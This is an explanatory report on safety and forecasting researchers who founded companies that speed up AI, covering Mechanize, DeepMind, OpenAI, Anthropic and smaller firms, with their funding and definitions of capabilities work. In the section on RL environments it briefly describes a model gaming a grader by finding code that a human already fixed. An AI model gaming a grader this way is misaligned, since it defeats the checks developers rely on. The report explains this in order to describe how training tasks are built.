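# AI safety and forecasting researchers who found companies that speed up AI

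## Which people, organisations and companies are meant

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, three researchers from a nonprofit that tracks and forecasts the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), started Mechanize, a company intended to speed that progress up. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they promised to provide the simulated workplaces and training data that AI would need for "the full automation of the economy", which they wanted as soon as possible.

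In an earlier case, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which now trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. Several other people who worked on AI safety, forecasting or evaluation have also moved to companies that make AI systems more capable. Some defenders of these companies think careful people should be the ones to build powerful AI, while others think faster AI is good for the world. Critics reply that the companies bring danger closer and betray the trust of the people who trained and paid their founders. The argument quickly becomes confused, partly because the founders came from different kinds of organisation and partly because "speeding up AI" can mean several things.

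### Where the founders came from

"The safety community" is a loose name for the researchers, funders and forum writers working to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, such as the risk that a very capable system escapes human control. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good, or to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion happens. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and date within the same circle, and whose friends often have jobs at the AI companies.

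Safety organisations look for ways to keep AI systems from doing harm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, does this through technical research and advice to others.

Forecasting organisations try to work out how fast AI is improving, what drives the improvement and how it will affect the economy. The main example here is Epoch AI, the former employer of Mechanize's founders. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. It now keeps databases of models, chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models and publishes forecasts. It does not describe itself as a safety organisation. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral" on the question. He also granted that many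 of its projects may help to advance the technology. For instance, OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions that is Epoch AI's best-known benchmark (a standard set of problems for measuring models).

Evaluation organisations test particular models to find out what they can do and how dangerous that is. METR, another nonprofit, is known for finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies to keep its judgement independent. The companies still give it access, and METR has published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in October 2026.

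People reach these jobs largely through fieldbuilding, the courses, fellowships, events, writing and grants meant to bring people into AI safety work. Some funders call this capacity-building. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Redwood Research refers would-be fellows to MATS and a similar programme, Astra, on its careers page.

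A fairly small group of donors pays for most of this work. The most relevant here is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By Transformer's count, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) According to Epoch AI's *Funders* page, Coefficient Giving gave the forecasting group nearly $22 million between June 2022 and April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and has given it about $26 million since. Epoch AI received smaller sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The same page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, so Epoch AI was working for AI companies well before any of its staff left to start one.

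### What capabilities work is

Capabilities work is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on their safety. To see what counts as capabilities work, a reader needs to know roughly how a company makes a system like ChatGPT.

The core is a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the program gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal but is nearly useless as an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar.

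Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to fix this. In reinforcement learning, the program tries something and receives a score, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer in ordinary conversation, so RLHF trains a second model to do the scoring. The developer first trains the language model to respond to users' questions at all. People then compare or rate its answers, and the developer trains the second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights to favour the kind of answer that people rate highly.

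Lambert credits RLHF with making the huge success of ChatGPT possible. Safety researchers care about RLHF because it trains models towards what people want, but it also turned the models from a curiosity into a product. Lambert adds that training on preferences makes models modestly more capable. Someone who improves RLHF may therefore be doing safety work and capabilities work at the same time, and no definition will separate the two.

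RL environments are less ambiguous. An RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, in which a model learns by reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain surveyed the trade for Epoch AI's newsletter with the help of 18 people who work in it. They describe a typical environment in which the model receives a folder of code with a bug, along with a programmer's tools. The model tries to fix the bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the program works. Other environments imitate an office, where the model might have to build a summary table in a copy of Excel or find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb.

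Good tasks are hard to make. A model learns nothing from a task if it always fails or always succeeds, because all its attempts get the same score, so several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. The grader also has to withstand cheating. For example, a model given a bug to fix may look for a later version of the code in which a human has already fixed it. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A test that shows what a model cannot yet do is close to an exercise that teaches the model to do it. One interviewee thought the best task builders were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used", a description that fits Epoch AI's staff.

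### Three ways to speed up AI

Acceleration here means bringing forward the date when AI reaches a given level of capability. It is measured in weeks, months or years.

A company can speed up AI most directly by training frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. Companies that do this, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. When a frontier lab trains a model that can do something no earlier model could, it directly brings forward the date when AI has that ability.

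A company can also sell frontier labs the data or training tasks they need. This was Mechanize's business, and the market for it has grown fast. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* reports that Fleet, a two-year-old start-up that builds such environments, was in talks for funding at a valuation of around $750 million. Larger suppliers have begun to buy smaller ones. SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) reports one such purchase in July.

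Labs still spend far more on computing power than on tasks. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026 at around $19 billion. But they argue that a lab without good tasks risks wasting much of the computing it devotes to reinforcement learning, so a supplier's share of the budget probably understates its importance. Google seems to have agreed, since in August 2026 it was in talks with Mechanize, then a firm of about 35 people, over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to improve Google's coding models (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). The Chinese portal 新浪网 reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that by September Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu had moved to Google DeepMind.

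The last way a company can speed up AI is by drawing in money and rivals. When it does well, investors see that they could make fortunes, and competitors hurry because they are afraid of falling behind. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) cites an estimate that AI took close to half of the world's venture funding in 2025, some $202 billion. Well-known founders can raise billions before they have anything to sell.

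The pressure on rivals is harder to document, though there is some evidence from Google. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described a company under "mounting pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying "We have to accelerate all this work". This is roughly what one would expect if a safety-minded lab were making its rivals speed up, but it is weak evidence. Google's models were late and some of its leading researchers had left, which would have worried its managers anyway, and OpenAI alone might have put plenty of pressure on it.

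### Which companies count

A capabilities company is one whose main product is more capable general AI, or the data, training tasks and tools used to produce it. Whether this report covers a company depends on what its founder did before, what it sells, and whether that product advances general capabilities or only a narrow skill.

Each of the three tests excludes some cases. Like Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Epoch AI and left to start his own organisation. But his organisation, Apollo Research, studies whether AI systems scheme against their users and how to control them, so it fails the test of what it sells. A former safety researcher whose start-up sold only software for reading X-rays would fail the test of generality. Epoch AI itself is harder to classify because AI companies find its benchmarks useful, but its main product is public information about AI.

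Mechanize, whose founders came from forecasting, is a clear case. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists earlier posts for Besiroglu and Barnett at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Besiroglu and Erdil were still working at Epoch AI when they announced the company. Mechanize sold training tasks meant to help AI do every kind of job.

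People disagree about whether Anthropic belongs in this group. It sells access to some of the strongest general models, but it also does a lot of safety research, and its defenders think it has to build those models to do that research where it matters most.

Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, is doubtful for a different reason. Its product would clearly fit, since it is meant to carry out AI research with less and less human help, but its founders may not, because a year or so on the staff of a company that cares about safety does not make someone a safety researcher. Behnam Neyshabur led a team on scientific reasoning at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Harsh Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research, according to *Investing in Mirendil*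 by Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), two of the company's investors. Neither account mentions any work on safety.

The tests show what kind of company something is, but not how much difference it makes. The counterfactual effect of a person, grant or company is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier lab buys 1,000 training tasks from a new start-up, and that without the start-up it would have bought 900 equally good ones from somebody else. The start-up's counterfactual effect is only 100 tasks. If those extra 100 let the lab reach some level of capability on 24 June instead of 1 July, the start-up has accelerated AI by one week.

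Replacements are often easy to find. Barber and Denain write that older data companies, the labs' own teams and a growing number of specialised start-ups make RL environments, and any of these might have filled part of the order. But the start-up's success might also draw more founders into the business, and then its effect would extend beyond its own sales. Similarly, if a fellowship pays for a researcher who would have entered the field a year later anyway, its effect is that one extra year, whether the researcher spends it on safety or at a capabilities company.

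## How people worried about AI risk helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of a small circle of people who worried about superintelligent machines well before most AI researchers took the idea seriously. DeepMind got one of its founders and an introduction to its first investor from this circle. OpenAI got much of its motive and later a large grant, and Anthropic got its founders' sense of purpose and most of its early money. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others, and a few probably made no difference to whether the company existed.

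### DeepMind

In the 2000s the main organisation working on AI risk was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit whose leading thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would not be safe by default, and that somebody had to work out in advance how to make one "friendly". The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected such machines to be built.

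Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had ties to people worried about AI risk before the company existed. He began a doctorate on AI in Switzerland in 2003, and according to TIME, his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize. The $10,000 came from the Singularity Institute's Canadian offshoot. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered germ a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

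Yet Legg doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem in theory first. Nobody knew how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area) would work, and he thought abstract analysis of its dangers would be very shaky until somebody did. He also worried that companies and governments might recognize the danger late, panic in secret and start an arms race.

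Demis Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he turned to neuroscience. He met Legg in 2009, when both were researchers in London, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* is the fullest account of the company and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis. In a passage reproduced in a LessWrong review, *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single team built it without rivals. He imagined an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre, something between the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*.

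DeepMind's first outside money came through the Singularity Institute's contacts. According to *Book Review*, an essay about Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel. Alton, in the Spectator article *The end is nigh*, says more cautiously that Yudkowsky played "a role" in the introduction. Shortform (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, with championing DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end.

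Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became involved later and played a smaller part. In 2009 a lawsuit kept him away from his work at Skype, and he began looking for other important things to do. He told Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, that he came across Yudkowsky's writings, found the argument very important and was soon giving money to groups working on the problem. His investment fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn himself has corrected the occasional claim that he and Thiel funded DeepMind from the start.

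DeepMind's founders didn't need the Singularity Institute to meet or to form their plan. Legg and Hassabis met through a university, and Hassabis had decided to build AGI by the end of his doctorate. But they had trouble raising money. Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012, apparently because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was soon spending half his time in California looking for funds, which he hated, and in 2014 he sold the company to Google. Raising money was this hard even with a strong team, so it would have been much harder in 2010 with nothing to show. The introduction to Thiel therefore probably got the company started sooner, and it may have saved it. But Legg was going to the Summit anyway, and someone else there could have introduced him. Tallinn's 1 per cent was almost certainly not decisive.

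### OpenAI

Hassabis did not fully trust Google with the technology, so as part of the sale he negotiated for a committee to oversee its use. He invited Elon Musk to join, partly to head off hard feelings, because Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014. The committee held a tense meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. Before the end of 2015, Musk had helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit rival. Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, writes that Hassabis was furious because he thought Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans under the pretense of good faith and then double-crossed him.

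OpenAI's founders said they were afraid of AI. Musk feared that it would replace humanity and that one big corporation would control it, and both fears concerned Google. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) opens its history of the AI race at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where he and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued about AI late at night. Page called it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing people, which Musk took badly. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said around the time of its founding that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI's opening statement was more sober, setting the benefits of human-level AI beside "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly".

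OpenAI's remedy was to spread AI as widely as possible so that no single company would own it, nearly the opposite of Hassabis's plan to gather the best people into one team. Fear may not fully explain the decision. Musk was bitter about losing DeepMind, and the LessWrong reviewer finds little evidence in Mallaby's account that the race was inevitable and much that Musk and Altman started it for their own reasons. Musk probably did believe that AI might end the world and also wanted to be the person who built it.

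People worried about AI risk mainly contributed to OpenAI's founding the idea that AGI was both possible and dangerous. Rich technologists supplied the money, pledging up to $1 billion. DeepMind would have had rivals anyway, because many companies were hiring neural-network researchers by 2015 and Google's lead would eventually have provoked competitors. But OpenAI's founders probably would not have started a nonprofit with the stated aim of building safe AGI if nobody had persuaded them of the danger and the possibility.

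### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

OpenAI received money from the safety community in March 2017, more than a year after it was founded, when Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasons at length, which makes the grant the best-documented link between the safety community and any of the labs.

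OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy made the larger proposal because it wanted influence more than any particular piece of research. It was looking for industry organisations that aimed to build transformative AI, advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected close involvement with such a lab to make safety research more respectable and create good jobs for people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and for serious analysis of future policy problems.

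Open Philanthropy also judged that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely become extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good forecast. Open Philanthropy knew it was supporting capabilities work, since it wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research. It expected continued progress in AI to be good for society on the whole, despite the risks.

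Open Philanthropy ended the page with an unusual disclosure. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later the Amodeis founded Anthropic. These ties don't show that the grant was a favour, but they do show how few people were involved and how much the main donor, its advisers and the lab it funded overlapped.

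Hoffman (2017), an early critic, reasoned in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that because OpenAI already had rich backers, the grant's main benefit must have been recognition as a safety venture from the field's most important donor. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. On this view, a young researcher who wanted to reduce AI risk could now join OpenAI with the community's approval. The argument is plausible, though nobody has measured how many people the grant reassured.

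In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked it over with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without Open Philanthropy's grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. Karnofsky had used the board seat to encourage OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it was hard to establish what had changed as a result.

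Another participant replied that starting up was the wrong test. OpenAI still had to produce something impressive enough to attract the $1 billion that Microsoft put in two years later, and research of this kind depends heavily on luck. The reply compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of being a winner. The comparison is easy to work through:

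- With the $30 million grant alone, OpenAI gets 30 draws, and its chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.
- With $100 million from other donors, its chance is about 63 per cent without the grant and 73 per cent with it, so the grant adds roughly 10 percentage points.
- With $1 billion from other donors, it is almost certain to win anyway, and the grant adds practically nothing.

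The answer therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could raise. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another pure research lab, pointed to the pledges of up to $1 billion. The commenter also recalled that Vicarious's investors had invested on the strength of smaller milestones and a good story, so a lab short of cash could usually raise a modest sum to keep going. But OpenAI received much less than the pledged amount. It said in 2024 that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was over a fifth of everything the nonprofit received, which puts OpenAI much nearer to the middle case than to the last one.

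The urn's odds are invented, so the 10 points should not be taken as an estimate. Still, "effectively 0%" is not very informative, since OpenAI already existed when the grant arrived. It would probably have survived without the money, perhaps by turning to commercial investors sooner. But the grant bought Open Philanthropy an influential seat on OpenAI's board. By early 2018 Musk had left the board, and OpenAI listed Karnofsky on it alongside Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

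### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman posted on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many of "us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the text.

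The part about DeepMind fits the story of the introduction to Thiel. The part about OpenAI has little support beyond Altman's own word, though he was there and few people are better placed to know. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is hard to take literally, because it leaves out the researchers who invented the methods, as well as Altman himself. Altman was also needling an opponent, who had in effect been telling the world that Altman and his peers were going to get everybody killed.

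Yudkowsky has written that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its participants did in their lives could matter by comparison. His complaint seems to be that people who understood the danger had been getting along until Musk set up a competitor and turned a cautious project into a race. People on forums sometimes say Yudkowsky has admitted that he helped bring both DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and made matters worse by his own standards. When one of them looked for the statement, only a half-remembered tweet about Musk turned up.

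Altman could be right whether or not Yudkowsky approves. Warning people that a machine would be immensely powerful can make some of them want to build it. But the effect on the world depends on who would otherwise have led AGI development. One defender of the outcome expected AGI to come from finance or from companies with no interest in safety, and thinks it was clearly better to have DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead. If so, Yudkowsky may have both sped up AGI and helped more careful companies take the lead in building it.

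### Anthropic

Dario Amodei had been hearing the safety argument for a decade before he founded Anthropic, and he began as a sceptic. In May 2011 he joined a telephone call between Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Tallinn about whether the Singularity Institute deserved support. In the transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn puts the chance of everybody dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compares the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answers that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different from what they expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought it most likely that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened. He also wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant if a company such as Google or Facebook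 changed their view of intelligent systems.

Karnofsky also objected that if the institute really understood AI, it should be able to produce something commercially useful, such as better translation or speech recognition. This would bring in money and prestige, and test how capable its people were. Tallinn did not think safety researchers had to make products, but he agreed that an AGI start-up could sensibly work that way, and he wanted many more safety-conscious groups, "be they commercial or not". Almost exactly ten years later, Tallinn was the lead investor in Amodei's safety-conscious AI company.

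Before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei had worked on both AI safety and large language models. In 2016 he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of ways in which AI systems might misbehave by accident. In 2017 he, Christiano and DeepMind's Legg helped write the paper that showed how to train AI agents from human preferences, which became the basis of RLHF. At OpenAI, Amodei became vice-president of research and oversaw the large language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), at least nine of their colleagues joined them at Anthropic.

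Among the other founders, Chris Olah had worked on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were better known for showing that language models improve predictably as they are made larger and trained on more data, which encouraged developers to build bigger ones. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. The group that left OpenAI cared about safety, but it also included several of the people who had done most to make OpenAI's models powerful, so it is misleading to describe it simply as OpenAI's safety team.

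The reasons Anthropic's founders left OpenAI are the least certain part of this history, because the evidence is largely what they have said since. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that the group believed models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, but that scale alone was not enough without work on making the models safe. He has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and has said that it made more sense to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with somebody else's. This argument for founding a careful lab is probably sincere, but it also serves his interests as the head of a competing company.

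Anthropic announced in 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors it named included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder with roots in effective altruism. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and James McClave also invested. Amodei said at the time that the company expected to focus on research at first, which suggests the investors were willing to wait for a product.

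Anthropic's next round, in 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. The company had about 40 staff by then. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led the investment. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of his close colleagues and fellow effective altruists, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX collapsed before the end of the year and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, but Anthropic had already received the money.

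Some version of Anthropic would have existed without these safety-minded investors, but their money probably made the company larger and more patient in its first two years. Its founders had built the most impressive language model in the world, so venture capitalists would surely have given them some money, though perhaps less, and would have asked sooner when the company would have a product to sell. In 2021, before ChatGPT, it wasn't yet clear that chatbots could be a huge business.

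Anthropic is the clearest of the three cases in which concern about AI risk helped start a company. If its founders had not cared about safety, most of them would presumably have stayed at OpenAI, and Anthropic would not have been founded. AI would not necessarily have progressed more slowly, though, since the same people would have gone on building large models at OpenAI.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

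Two later companies came out of OpenAI by a similar route. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, had spent most of his career making neural networks more capable. In 2023 he began co-leading its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. That November Sutskever joined other board members in briefly removing Altman. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company announced that its only goal was to build a safe superintelligence and that it would sell no other product along the way. Sutskever's stated motive was clearly safety, but he was famous enough to raise money from ordinary investors and did not need the safety community's donors.

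John Schulman, another of OpenAI's co-founders, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, like Amodei and Olah. He invented one of the reinforcement learning methods that made RLHF practical and led much of the work that turned a language model into ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and he counts as one of its founders. He was plainly serious about alignment, but Murati had her own reasons for starting the company, and it would very likely have existed without him.

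### Where the three labs stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had built the strongest AI models available to the public. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough idea of the gaps between them. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace five points is a little over four months of progress. Within a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level.

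Little remains of the protections that Hassabis negotiated for DeepMind in 2014. According to the Millicosm *Book Review*, there is no longer an oversight committee, Google has absorbed the lab completely, and it sells military technology to the government. By the time Hassabis stepped back in August, he was describing humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). A week later, the Millicosm review called Google at best a distant third and predicted that it would slowly become irrelevant. That was premature, because by October Google had released Gemini 4, which put it back among the leaders.

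Anthropic, the youngest of the three, filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's account of the filing, ordinary shareholders will have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The trust has no end date, although its powers can be amended. On nearly everything else, 50.1 per cent of the vote belongs to a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company they own. That arrangement ends only if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without giving up any of the vote.

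## Other cases, and how common the move is

Apart from Mechanize and the frontier labs, clear cases of safety researchers starting capabilities companies are hard to find, and the best candidate is a company with three employees. Many small AI companies have founders who care about safety, but nearly all fail at least one of the three tests (the founder's background, the product and its generality).

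### Small companies with safety-minded founders

Calaveras AI sells frontier labs computer code to train their models on. Built In's *Calaveras AI*, an entry in a directory of technology employers, reports that four labs have bought the data, which totals more than 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The company also builds RL environments for coding, a newer part of its business. Calaveras AI's *Software Engineer*, a job advert, offers a base salary of $200,000 to more than $500,000 to engineers who can help "replicate our success in RL". The product easily counts as speeding up AI. Although coding is only one skill, the labs build it into general-purpose models, and Calaveras also offers data for other office work.

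The career of Calaveras's chief executive also fits this pattern. According to Stackforce, a site that compiles professional profiles, Alana X. spent three months in 2022 and 2023 as an intern at METR, then called ARC Evals, testing GPT-4 before its release. Alana X. then worked for a month at the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing worst-case outcomes from AI, and spent two months as a MATS scholar. The profile describes the MATS work as "figuring out how to align ai. (haven't solved it yet)". Alana X. next spent a year running evaluations at Magic, an AI coding start-up, and has led Calaveras since July 2025.

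That makes about six months of safety work by somebody at the start of a career. Stackforce lists the job title as chief executive, not founder, although in a company of three people the two are usually the same. Calaveras therefore probably passes all three tests. But a beginner who tries safety research and moves on is very different from a senior researcher who leaves a safety organisation to start a company that speeds up AI.

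Mirendil is much bigger, and its planned AI researcher would clearly be a capabilities product, but its founders fit less well because it would be odd to count their careers as a loss to safety research. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1 billion before it had a product. The founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, met at Google in 2019, joined Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025. Neyshabur had spent more than five years at Google's parent company, where he helped lead research on reasoning for the Gemini models.

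Generally Intelligent, now called Imbue, fails the test for the same reason. When it launched in 2022, it gave its mission as creating "safe, robust, and capable AI systems" and said it admired Chris Olah's interpretability work at Anthropic. It also released Avalon, a simulator in which academics could train AI agents by reinforcement learning without building very large models. But its founders, Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht, had previously run a recruiting start-up. If a stated aim of safety were enough to pass, the test would exclude hardly anyone, because plenty of people who build AI say they want it to be safe.

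Encultured AI, by contrast, had founders with a background in safety, but it doesn't qualify because the product they announced was meant for safety experiments. One founder, Andrew Critch, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute) and at a safety research centre in Berkeley. The other, Nick Hay, had co-written a paper on what the emotions of mammals could teach people who want AI to share human values. They planned a virtual world that ordinary customers would use and in which researchers could test whether AI systems respected and looked after people. The company described part of this platform as "a suite of environments, tasks, and tools", which is close to what Calaveras sells. Encultured would have qualified if it had sold those environments to frontier labs as training material.

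Conjecture's product also rules it out as a case. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* describes a safety research organisation founded in 2021 by Connor Leahy and others worried about existential risk. Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away, so he moved from capabilities work towards safety. Goodfire, from which MATS recruits some of its mentors, sells interpretability tools. Developers could use a better understanding of their models to improve them, but the same is true of a great deal of safety research, so a definition that included Goodfire would include much of the field.

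Former staff of the evaluation organisations have also started companies, but these companies mostly sell safety products. For example, a MATS alumnus who had tested GPT-4 for METR as a contractor co-founded PRISM Eval, which sells tests that use automated attacks to find weaknesses in AI systems. Another person who helped METR test GPT-4 ended up running a company that sells training material to the labs.

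| Company | Founder's earlier post | Product | Year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calaveras AI | METR intern and MATS scholar (the chief executive) | Code data and RL environments for frontier labs | 2025 | Probably passes |
| Mirendil | AI research at Google and Anthropic | AI that carries out AI research | 2026 | Fails on founders |
| Generally Intelligent | Recruiting start-up | General AI agents | 2022 | Fails on founders |
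| Encultured AI | Safety research institutes | Platform for safety experiments | 2022 | Fails on product |
| Conjecture | EleutherAI | Safety research | 2021 | Fails on product |
| PRISM Eval | METR contractor and MATS scholar | Automated tests for weaknesses | By 2024 | Fails on product |

### Where alumni of the training programmes go

The best evidence on how common the move is comes from fieldbuilding programmes, some of which track their alumni. A list of companies cannot show this, because it leaves out everyone who stayed in safety work.

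MATS publishes the most data on its alumni's careers. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46 per cent) answered. Of those, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control, which is work on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad aims. Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research on their own. Only one person (1.4 per cent) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

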